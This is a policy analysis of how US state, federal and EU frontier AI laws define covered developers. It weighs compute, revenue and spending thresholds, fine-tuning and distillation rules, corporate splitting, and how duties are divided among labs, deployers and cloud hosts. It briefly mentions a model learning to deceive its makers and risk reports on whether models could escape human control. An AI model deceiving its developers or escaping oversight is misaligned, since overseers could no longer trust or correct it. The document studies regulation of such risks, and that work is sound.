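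Even so, the claim that a bill with the framework's company condition would cover "most of Silicon Valley" looks exaggerated, since most start-ups would remain exempt. Regularly raising the compute threshold would remove much of the remaining overreach. The framework's yearly review could lead to such increases, but the draft bill apparently gives officials little power to change the rules. A higher threshold would also exempt dangerous models that need less compute, so narrowing the definition of AI revenue would probably be safer.

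### What coverage would cost a non-developer

Some duties would require almost nothing of a company without a frontier model. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without its compute condition, so that the bank became a large developer. The bill requires a safety framework that "applies to each frontier model of such developer". The bank has no such models, so its framework would cover nothing. The bank would still have to publish the framework, review it every year and hire an independent auditor to check its compliance.

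Other duties would require real work. Anthropic's framework calls for a risk report every six months on "all models the developer serves externally", including those below the compute threshold. If the retailer had this duty, it would have to assess whether its shopping assistant could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, or escape human control. It would need outside specialists to answer these questions about a model that Meta trained and anyone can download. The government would probably learn little from their report that it couldn't learn by testing Llama directly.

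Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of company-wide duties would also apply to a covered firm that builds no frontier model. The regular reports they propose would include models that a company only stores, so a covered bank would have to describe how it had tested the ones it had downloaded. It might also have to publish a model spec for its customer chatbot and appoint a chief risk officer. Such duties make a wrongly drawn trigger more burdensome, because they apply even when the firm has no frontier model.

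The burden would vary widely. A large bank already has a chief risk officer, security testing and staff who write reports for regulators, so it could extend existing routines. The retailer might have to create most of these from scratch. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have endorsed Illinois's SB 315 if they expected compliance to be onerous. That is good evidence about laboratories that already employ safety teams, but it doesn't show how onerous the same duties would be for a supermarket.

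Penalties could be the largest risk. Anthropic wants fines to scale with global annual revenue. If the retailer failed to file a report on its shopping assistant, a fine of 1 percent would cost it $500 million, more than eight times its yearly AI budget. The draft Great American AI Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A firm that filed 90 days late because it hadn't realized the law covered it could owe up to $90 million. Large companies near a threshold would therefore pay for legal advice and perhaps for unnecessary compliance.

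Regulators would lose time as well. If a spending test covered 60 companies and only ten were frontier developers, regulators would receive 240 quarterly reports a year, 200 of them from firms the law wasn't meant for. Most would be short, but an official would still have to read each one.

Legislators could reduce these burdens by letting a covered company certify, perhaps on a single page, that it neither trains nor plans to train a frontier model. The certificate would suspend the company's other duties. But the law would still have to define a frontier model by compute or capability so that the company could tell whether it qualified. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead rely on a narrow definition of research, which avoids a numerical threshold for models but leaves more to the judgment of officials and courts.

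## How company tests miss frontier developers

If a law covers a bank by mistake, a one-page certificate can release the bank. Missing a frontier developer is harder to correct. Under a pure company test, a developer below the threshold has no duties and files nothing, so officials may learn about it only when it releases a model or has an accident.

### Laboratories with investors but no customers

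Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest current example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two partners in June 2024. Fortune reported in February 2025 that it had no revenue but was raising money at a valuation above $30 billion. It still had no product in July 2026, when Nvidia bought a substantial stake. SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first model might be close.

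No revenue threshold, however low, covers a company that sells nothing. A spending threshold could, though perhaps not soon enough. SSI has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to Economist figures cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* It had therefore raised about $3 billion in the two years before Nvidia's investment, and would have had to spend a third of that on research in one year to reach the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text. It may well plan to spend more than that in 2027, in which case the text would cover it from January 1. Outsiders don't know how much computing power SSI has used for training, so it may not be a frontier developer yet.

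Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has raised $2 billion. It sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, so it has some revenue, though Singh gives no figure. A revenue test would cover the company once it sold enough of Tinker, but those sales have little to do with how capable its own models are. A $1 billion spending test would cover it only if it spent, or planned to spend, half the money it has raised in a single year.

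The Economist counted 29 such laboratories, all founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. That averages less than $800 million each, which is too little to spend $1 billion in a year. Fewer than 35 percent had put anything on sale. Most of the 29 have probably never trained a frontier model, and legislators meant to exempt firms like them. But if one of them does train such a model, a test based on sales or spending will probably miss it.

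Legislators could miss fewer frontier developers by covering any company that meets either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gives the examples of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Including capital spending would count the money a laboratory spends on buying its own chips.

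### Cheap models and missing accounts

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, reached the frontier, or close to it, with a small training run. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

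That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 in the state laws. DeepSeek priced the chip time at under $6 million, leaving out staff and earlier experiments. By the same formula, Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, used about 3 × 10^24 operations for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. Both models used too little compute to meet a combined test, whatever the companies earned or spent. The European Commission could have covered them by using its power to designate models below the EU's threshold.

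A company that trains a model cheaply may still have a large research budget, and DeepSeek's total spending is unknown. DeepSeek raised $7.5 billion in June 2026 at a $50 billion valuation, as thezvi noted, so it could now afford to spend $1 billion a year. A developer that trains cheaply may stay below a spending threshold for only a few years, because success attracts investors.

If DeepSeek did pass a threshold, an American official would have trouble proving it. DeepSeek is private and doesn't publish accounts like those of a listed American firm. Even American laboratories rarely do. Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and would be the first standalone frontier developer to list, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Its audited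 results for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A regulator can demand an American company's accounts, but it has little power over a foreign company with no staff or customers in the country.

Revenue is an even worse guide for open-weight models, because a free download brings in no money. However, officials can download the model too, then count its parameters and test its abilities without the developer's help. A capability test may therefore be easier than a company test to apply to a foreign open-weight developer. Officials could also turn to American companies that use the model. Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for its Copilot assistant in June, thezvi reported. Microsoft would exceed any revenue threshold, but it didn't train the model.

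### Universities, charities and public laboratories

Company tests can be too lenient or too strict with developers that aren't businesses. According to Mondaq, the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, unless they later transferred the intellectual property to a commercial entity. California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A large university with a hospital takes in far more than $500 million a year, so if it trained a frontier model, California might treat it as a large developer even if the project's budget was modest.

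Accountants record donations to a nonprofit as revenue, but they don't record an investor's purchase of new shares that way. Under SB 53's revenue test, a nonprofit that received $600 million in gifts could therefore count as large, while a start-up that raised $2 billion from investors would not. The law doesn't define gross revenue, so a court might have to decide whether gifts count.

Spending tests could miss researchers who get their computing power free. SB 53 directs a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would ideally be placed within the University of California. If the state funds and builds it, a university team might train a large model there while spending almost nothing. A spending test would exempt that team, but a compute test would still count all the operations used in training.

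Government laboratories are probably outside SB 53 for other reasons. The act places duties on a "person", a word courts often read to exclude the state. According to the copy of the statute in the AGORA database, catastrophic risk doesn't include risk from lawful federal government activity. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. California could hardly supervise a federal weapons laboratory anyway. Congress could, but a revenue test wouldn't work, because a government laboratory is publicly funded and may sell nothing.

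### Running the tests backward

The history of today's developers offers a rough check on company tests. The table gives the date of each company's first frontier model and the years in which it passed $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending. A company's "first frontier model" is the one that established it among the leaders, which is a matter of judgment. The fourth column applies SB 53's revenue rule as if it had always been law.

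| Developer | First frontier model | First year above $500 million in revenue | Revenue rule applies from | First year above $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2023 (estimate) | January 2024 | 2023 or 2024 (estimate) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3, March 2024 | 2025 | January 2026 | 2024 (estimate) |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 2025, after it bought X (estimate) | The start, through affiliates | 2024, counting chips (estimate) |
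| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The best revenue figures are for Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts its revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so it must have passed the $500 million threshold by June. But the rule uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so Anthropic would have become a large developer only in January 2026, 22 months after Claude 3 came out. Under the $100 million threshold in an earlier version of SB 53, it would have become one a year sooner.

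Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so it spent about $2.4 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $1.20 billion of the $2.33 billion spent in the first half of 2025 went to training, research and internal use, or just over half. If the share was the same in 2024, Anthropic spent nearly $1.3 billion on research computing that year, excluding salaries. If it had budgeted for this in advance, Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause on planned spending would have covered the company from January 2024, two years earlier than the revenue rule. That is two months before Claude 3 came out, though probably too late for much of that model's training.

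The dates for OpenAI are less certain. It launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and so earned little that year, but press reports put its revenue at an annual rate of about $2 billion by the end of 2023. On these estimates, the revenue rule would have applied about ten months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and 17 months after it finished training the model in August 2022. If GPT-3, from 2020, counts as its first frontier model, the delay exceeds three years. The accounts that became public don't show when OpenAI's research first cost $1 billion. They cover 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

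xAI shows how much an affiliate clause can matter. Its own sales were small when it released Grok 3, but Elon Musk also controlled SpaceX, which earned billions. SB 53 adds the revenue of companies under common control, so it would have treated xAI as a large developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. The estimate of its research spending rests mainly on the data center of about 100,000 chips that it built in 2024, and a test that left out capital spending might give a later year.

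Anthropic's revenue passed the threshold well after the company reached the frontier, and OpenAI's probably did too. The same comparison can't be made for DeepSeek without its accounts. A developer has to pay for a model before it can sell it, so spending is an earlier sign of a frontier developer than revenue. A revenue test based on last year's accounts adds a further delay. In a business where one company's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, that delay can span several model releases.

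### A start-up with $2 billion and no revenue

A hypothetical start-up has raised $2 billion, sells nothing and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. At the chip prices used earlier, the run costs about $210 million to $380 million. Including experiments and salaries, the start-up spends $700 million in its first year and plans to spend $1.1 billion in its second.

SB 53 makes the company a frontier developer on the day its training run begins. From then on, it must report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not stop them or punish them for doing so. It must inform them of this right, for example through a yearly notice. If it releases the model, it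 must also publish the basic report on languages, uses and restrictions.

A company like this may not release its model for years. SB 53 requires the report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. The start-up could use its model to write code and run experiments throughout its second year without publishing anything about it.

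SB 53 also gives the state little means of enforcing the lighter duties. Its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, according to the statute's text in AGORA. If the start-up hid a serious incident, the attorney general would have to find another law to sue under. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue and recover legal fees.

If California also treated any frontier developer that met Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test as large, the start-up would take on all the heavier duties on the first day of its second year. It would also need an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns, and it could face penalties. For a laboratory with no customers, the most valuable rules are probably those on protecting unreleased parameters and on internal use.

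However, the spending test would have added no coverage in the first year, while the model was in training. If the start-up had spent more slowly, at $650 million a year for three years, the test would never have covered it. The FRONTIER Act's three-year count would have reached $1.95 billion by the end, but the Act's large tier also requires revenue. A lower spending threshold would fix this but would also cover more firms. If that threshold applied only to companies that had begun training a model above 10^26 operations, few of those extra firms would be harmless.

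### Splitting a company to stay below the threshold

Some developers might deliberately avoid coverage by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. For example, a developer that spends $1.8 billion a year on research could split the work among three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. The sample text refers to what "an individual or entity" has spent, so read literally it covers none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law has dealt with such maneuvers before, and list several doctrines that courts and regulators use.

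Common control tests, which come from banking law, are the simplest. They treat a parent and the companies it controls as a group, and owning 25 percent of a class of voting shares is enough for control. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator would add the three budgets and get $1.8 billion.

The integrated enterprise test, which comes from labor law, treats separate companies as one employer when their operations are interconnected and they share owners, managers and a central labor relations policy. The 1965 Supreme Court case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite involved a threshold much like the ones in AI laws. A radio station in Mobile, Alabama, earned too little by itself to fall under the federal labor board's rules, but the court counted the combined receipts of the group of stations it belonged to, which were high enough.

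Veil piercing allows a court to ignore a company's separate legal existence, usually to make its owner pay its debts. Bankruptcy courts have a related power, called substantive consolidation, to pool the assets and debts of connected companies. The cases cited for these two doctrines show that judges can be reluctant to use them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian run over by a taxi sued a man accused of dividing his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make the man personally liable. In *Owens Corning* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to consolidate the companies.

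Legislators would therefore do better to write a common control rule into the statute, as California did, than to rely on judges to disregard a corporate structure afterward. With such a rule, the risk that companies will split to avoid regulation seems small. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that a bad-faith split would be obvious. That is persuasive for a company the size of OpenAI, but a start-up with $1.2 billion to spend might have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping two businesses apart. A control rule makes it unnecessary to examine its motives.

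A control rule doesn't cover investors who don't control the developer, however rich they are. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders. If SB 53 had been law in March 2024, Anthropic would still have had the lighter duties of a small developer unless Amazon or Google controlled it, and no one would have had to evade the law.

### If dangerous abilities spread to smaller firms

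A control rule can't help if dozens of unrelated small firms learn to build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company test might be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons.

They argue that regulating the most advanced developers would still be necessary. Those developers would face some risks that others didn't, such as a model that learned during training to deceive its makers in sophisticated ways. Other risks would be greater at the frontier, because a more capable agent could do more with the same knowledge of pathogens. Someone would also have to find out what the newest models could do, and a few large companies would control those models.

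Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for frontier developers that a company test misses. They suggest that legislators might write a second company test if only a manageable number of firms could build a particular kind of dangerous model, but doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They say strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They have more faith in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

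The strength of this answer depends on how far behind the followers are. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models available, were six or seven months behind. In June 2026, thezvi wrote that the two best models then available, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were substantially ahead of everyone else's on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests. Claude Fable 5, which the government had suspended, was well ahead of both. Yet the open-weight model GLM 5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on a benchmark made from the puzzle game Opus Magnum. A lead on average doesn't guarantee a lead in every skill, and only a few particular skills are relevant to a law against catastrophes.

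Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model with 10^26 operations in January and finds that it has a dangerous new ability. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, training a model with that ability will take only about 3.5 × 10^25 operations by August. A small company could then publish an open-weight model with the same ability. The company would be under every revenue and spending threshold discussed here, and its model would be under the state laws' compute threshold.

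Seven months is enough warning to be useful. A company test would cover the leading laboratory, which would have to assess the ability, and officials could prepare before the small company's model appeared. To that extent, Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that a company test stays necessary. But seven months is very little time to strengthen power grids, hospitals and water systems, some of which run on decades-old equipment. Ball and Ramakrishnan's resilience plan works only if governments begin well before a laboratory reports the danger.

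A more immediate problem with a second company test is that it would mostly bind American firms with weaker models. Few firms publish open-weight models close to the frontier, so the number is manageable for now, but the leading ones are Chinese, and an American legislature can't make them write safety plans or admit auditors. The government could learn more about the danger by testing each strong open-weight model as soon as it appears, which it can do without deciding whether any law covers the developer.

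## Who counts as the developer when several parties shape a model

Officials can test an open-weight model without deciding who is responsible for it. But a law that requires a safety plan has to specify who must write it, even if only the model's characteristics determine whether the law applies. That choice is easy when one company trains a model and runs it on its own computers. It is harder when several companies are involved. For example, a laboratory may publish a model's parameters, another firm may fine-tune or distil the model, and a software company may build an agent around the result and run it on a cloud company's chips. Each of these firms may have a parent company or large investors, and someone else may later buy the finished model.

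### Training a model or putting it on the market

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its duties on anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. The New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, uses the same wording. Firms that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models don't count as frontier developers under the New York law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

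The EU's AI Act places its duties on a "provider", which is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. When a consortium builds a model, its coordinator is usually the provider. When a firm uploads its model to a public website, the provider is the firm rather than the website's owner. If a bank hires a laboratory to train a model and the bank releases it under its own name, the bank is the provider, according to European Commission guidelines (2025). The result could differ under California's SB 53, because the laboratory clearly trained the model and the bank could argue that it trained nothing.

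The EU also has a rule for models whose developers don't offer them in Europe. Suppose an American laboratory clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, but a Canadian company builds the model into an app and sells the app in France. The Canadian company then becomes the model's provider. This ensures that someone is responsible for every model on the European market, but the Canadian company may have to document training it had no part in.

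### Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model

SB 53 leaves unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The act counts the computing operations used in the original training run plus those in any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, every fine-tuned version is therefore above the threshold. Since fine-tuning is a kind of training, the company has arguably trained a frontier model.

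On this broad reading, a retailer that spent $3,000 adapting such a model for its shopping assistant would be a frontier developer, and a large one if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

But to be a frontier developer under the act, a person must also have used, or intend to use, at least as much computing power to train the model as the 10^26 specification requires. A narrow reading counts only the operations that the person itself carried out or plans to carry out, which would exempt the retailer.

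The narrow reading is probably right. Under the broad reading, the extra condition would do little except cover unfinished training runs, and courts usually try to give every clause some effect. The narrow reading also fits the bill's purpose, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". However, the act requires courts to construe it liberally, which is an argument for the broad reading. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical definitions cover them.

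The narrow reading also has a gap, because it can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. If a laboratory pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated firm adds 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.3 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But neither firm alone has used 10^26 operations, so nobody has to publish a report on the model.

New York's act could close this gap for firms that cooperate, because it defines a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". California's SB 1047 used the same phrase, but SB 53 doesn't define "person".

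### Two firms fine-tune the same model

The rules are easiest to compare with a single example. A laboratory trains an open-weight model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Two firms fine-tune it, one with 3 × 10^24 operations and the other with 5 × 10^25.

Some of the rules depend on cost. The earlier hardware example implies a rate of about $126 million for 10^26 operations. At that rate, the original run costs $151 million, the smaller fine-tuning $3.8 million and the larger one $63 million. The table includes two rules that never took effect, from the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which is the RAISE Act as first signed.

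| Rule | What makes the fine-tuning firm responsible | Firm that adds 3 × 10^24 | Firm that adds 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, narrow reading | More than 10^26 operations of its own | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, broad reading | Any further training | Covered | Covered |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | More than 4 × 10^25 operations | Exempt | Covered |
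| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Exempt | Covered |
| SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Exempt | Covered |
| RAISE Act as first signed | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Exempt | Exempt |

The firm that adds 5 × 10^25 operations uses more compute than Meta needed to train Llama 3.1-405B from scratch, and it may well give the model abilities that the original laboratory never tested. Under the narrow reading of SB 53, this firm has no duties. The broad reading covers the firm, but it also covers the $3,000 retailer. A separate threshold for fine-tuning, like those in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines, avoids both problems.

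### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, a rough guide to whether the changes are significant enough to alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission called the issue "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications" in draft guidelines, PYMNTS reported. The Commission now expects few modifications to cross the threshold, though more may do so as firms spend more on them.

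The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed number, a firm could become a provider just by choosing a bigger model to adapt. The final version of SB 1047 used a fixed number, but an earlier draft seems to have used a fraction. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi describes a clause under which the original developer would disclose its compute so that others could divide the figure by four.

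Disclosure also affects who counts as a provider in Europe. If the original model poses systemic risk and a firm modifying it doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the firm has to use a third of the EU's general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the example, the true threshold is 12 times as high. If the firm that adds 3 × 10^24 operations used a fifth more, it would become a provider only because the laboratory had kept its compute figure secret.

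Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the rule applies only to outside firms, not to the original developer. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it can be hard to tell which of them is modifying it. In that case, the European Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor, which favors leaving the duties with the developer.

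A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. This is reasonable for a firm that adds 5 × 10^25 operations, since the original developer could hardly have predicted the effect.

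A chain of firms could escape the one-third rule. If three firms each added 3.6 × 10^25 operations to the example model, one after another, each would stay below the threshold, but the final model would have used 1.9 times the original model's compute.

A more serious weakness is that some dangerous changes need very little compute. A firm that removes a model's safeguards may use less than a thousandth of the original compute. The underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk could still cover the firm, but if it relied on the numerical guide, it would conclude that it was exempt. Colorado's SB 205, a law about discrimination by AI systems, did not use a compute test. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains that the law extended developers' duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system, especially if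 the change created a new risk of discrimination. This test is tied more closely to the danger, but a firm has to study the effects of its changes before it knows whether the law covers it.

SB 1047 dealt with small changes by making the original developer partly responsible for "covered model derivatives", such as copies and lightly fine-tuned versions. But the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million. Under a literal reading, the version that cost $3.8 million to fine-tune would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless someone combined it with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, and its effect would have been limited because the original developer still had to test the risks of later modification before release.

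### Distilled models

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in the Assembly (*A. 6453*), treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 kept this rule only for distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed the rule.

The clause in the signed version mainly covered large developers' own smaller models and would have constrained outside firms less than it appeared to. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model, but it would have had no duties because it had spent far less than $100 million on training.

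The clause would also have been hard to enforce against an outsider, who might not know whether the stronger model met the act's compute and cost thresholds. The act also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" but set no test for this. The stronger model's developer could help by checking its records for customers who had collected unusually large numbers of answers, but it couldn't see what they did with the answers.

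Under the current New York law, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The EU's one-third rule doesn't clearly apply, because a firm that distils a model usually trains a separate one instead of modifying the original.

### Parents, hosts and buyers

SB 53 adds up revenue across affiliates, but the duties stay with the subsidiary that trains the model, and the act has no similar rule for compute. If one subsidiary pretrained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company added 5 × 10^25, California would need a court to treat them as one developer. A statutory rule that combines affiliates' compute would be simpler.

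Under SB 1047, a court had to disregard the corporate structure of affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable for penalties if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged that structure to avoid liability and it would frustrate the state's recovery. The RAISE Act as introduced had a nearly identical clause, but the signed version did not. Such a clause helps the state collect a penalty after a violation, but it doesn't establish in advance which affiliate should write the safety plan.

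SB 1047 would also have given duties to cloud companies. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company would have had to identify the customer, record how it paid, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. These duties suit a cloud company, which knows who is renting its chips but may know nothing about the model. They would have applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed used earlier. The 35,000 chips in the hardware example would not have been covered, though they could train a model above 10^26 operations in 100 days. SB 53 has no such rules.

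A sale can separate a model from the firm that trained it. Under the RAISE Act as first signed, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the buyer became the large developer. The amended act has no such clause. It requires a large frontier developer to renew its filing with the state when ownership of a model changes, but a buyer that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer.

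How the rules apply therefore depends on how the buyer structures the purchase. If an oil company buys the laboratory, the laboratory remains a frontier developer and the oil company's revenue counts toward the laboratory's size. If the oil company buys only the model and runs it unchanged, the oil company may have no duties, while the laboratory keeps its legal status but no longer controls the model. Lawmakers should restore the original transfer clause and extend it to buyers that get exclusive control while the seller keeps some minor right.

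### Separating models from systems

A software company can make a model more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without training it. Whether that counts as changing the model depends on where the line is drawn between an AI model and an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found that most official definitions of the two terms derive from reports by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Successive OECD revisions made the boundary less clear.

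They propose to define a model as its trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, any other components, and the configuration that connects them. Standing instructions to the model, searchable databases and an agent's tools and memory belong to the system. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a firm trains and attaches to an existing model, is part of the model.

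Under these definitions, a firm that trains an adapter changes the model, while a firm that gets the same improvement from better instructions and tools changes only the system. An official can check which of these a firm did, but the distinction doesn't necessarily reflect how dangerous the result is. Models can complete much longer hacking tasks when they use more tokens, so a company whose software lets customers use many tokens productively could greatly increase what a model can do without becoming its developer.

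EU law already distinguishes the provider of an AI system from the provider of the model inside it. A company that builds another firm's model into its product may be the system's provider, and so have the AI Act's duties for such systems, while the original firm remains the model's provider. The systemic-risk duties generally stay with the model's provider, who may never see the agent software. The European Commission's guidelines don't clearly define an AI model, so Sun and colleagues think it is still uncertain which changes to a model make a firm the provider of a new one.

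SB 53 further blurs the boundary between model and system. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is almost word for word the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. A lawyer could therefore argue that an agent and all its software are one model. This probably wouldn't make the software company a frontier developer, because it still hasn't trained anything.

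A criminal case in Shanghai shows that courts can hold an app's developers responsible for their own choices even when the app uses another company's language model. AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, often produced sexually explicit text. Its developers argued that the model could already produce such text. In September 2025, a court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit, relying on evidence that they had changed the model's instructions, weakened its safety constraints and designed the app to encourage such conversations. Sun and colleagues think their definitions lead to the same result.

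The case concerned an app that had already caused harm, whereas frontier laws try to prevent it. To cover software companies before an accident, a legislature would have to include systems explicitly. Sun and colleagues recommend this instead of stretching the word "model". One possibility is to require a company that builds an agent on a frontier model to test the agent for dangerous abilities if it performs much better than the model's developer reported. SB 1047 addressed this risk by counting a model combined with other software as a derivative, but it made the original developer responsible for the assessment.

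### Dividing the duties by control

Fine-tuning and software often come from the same company. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant might start with an open-weight model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and add 9 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It might then build an agent around the resulting model and offer the agent through a cloud company.

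The coding company becomes a provider under the EU's one-third rule because it added three times the original compute. Its model may also fall under the systemic-risk rules, because the combined compute of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold. SB 53 covers neither firm. Even if a law covered the model, no single firm would be best placed to carry out all the duties.

| Duty | What it requires | Who has it in this example |
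|---|---|---|
| Describe the training | Records of data and compute | The original laboratory for its run, the coding company for the later training |
| Keep unreleased parameters secure | Control of the computers that store them | The coding company and its cloud host |
| Test for dangerous abilities | The finished agent and expert testers | The coding company has the agent; the laboratory may have more of the experts |
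| Detect misuse and report incidents | Records of what users and agents do | Mainly the coding company |
| Shut the service down | Control of the running copies | The coding company and its cloud host |
| Decide whether to publish the original parameters | Sole possession of them | The laboratory, before release |

If the law made the laboratory the only developer, the laboratory would have to report incidents on a service it couldn't see. The coding company, if it were the only developer, would have to describe pretraining it knew little about. The AI Act normally requires a model's provider to give technical information to companies that build on the model, but it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk. The laboratory's model is well below the systemic-risk threshold, so the laboratory could withhold details that the coding company needs to assess a more powerful version.

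SB 1047 divided some duties by control. The original developer had to secure the derivatives it controlled, report incidents involving them and be able to shut them down. It did not have these duties for other derivatives, but it had to take reasonable care to prevent any derivative from causing critical harm, because its choices before release affected all of them. This division is more sensible than giving one firm every duty. Legislators could extend it by giving firms that fine-tune or host a model the duties that match their control over it.

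The main danger is that each firm will say another is responsible. New York's amended act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. That is fair in a dispute over damages, but someone has to write a safety plan before anything goes wrong. Legislators could leave each duty with the original developer until an identifiable company takes over the control that the duty requires, and make both companies record the change. Sun and colleagues would let companies divide responsibilities by contract, as long as someone identifiable bears each one. SB 1047 was stricter and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers in exchange for access.

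Control also can't determine which models a law should cover. Every company that runs a chatbot controls something, so a law based on control alone would reach most of the economy. A law still has to select the models or firms first, using a compute, capability or company test. For fine-tuning, a threshold such as the EU's could then determine who must repeat the full risk assessment. Companies that make smaller changes would only have to secure their versions and report serious incidents.

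Dividing duties by control works worst when an individual downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. That person controls the altered copy but is unlikely to file a report, so the laboratory has to take precautions before release. The RAISE Act as first signed required developers to test whether someone could modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that increased the risk. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require frameworks, but those frameworks need not cover any of these possibilities specifically.
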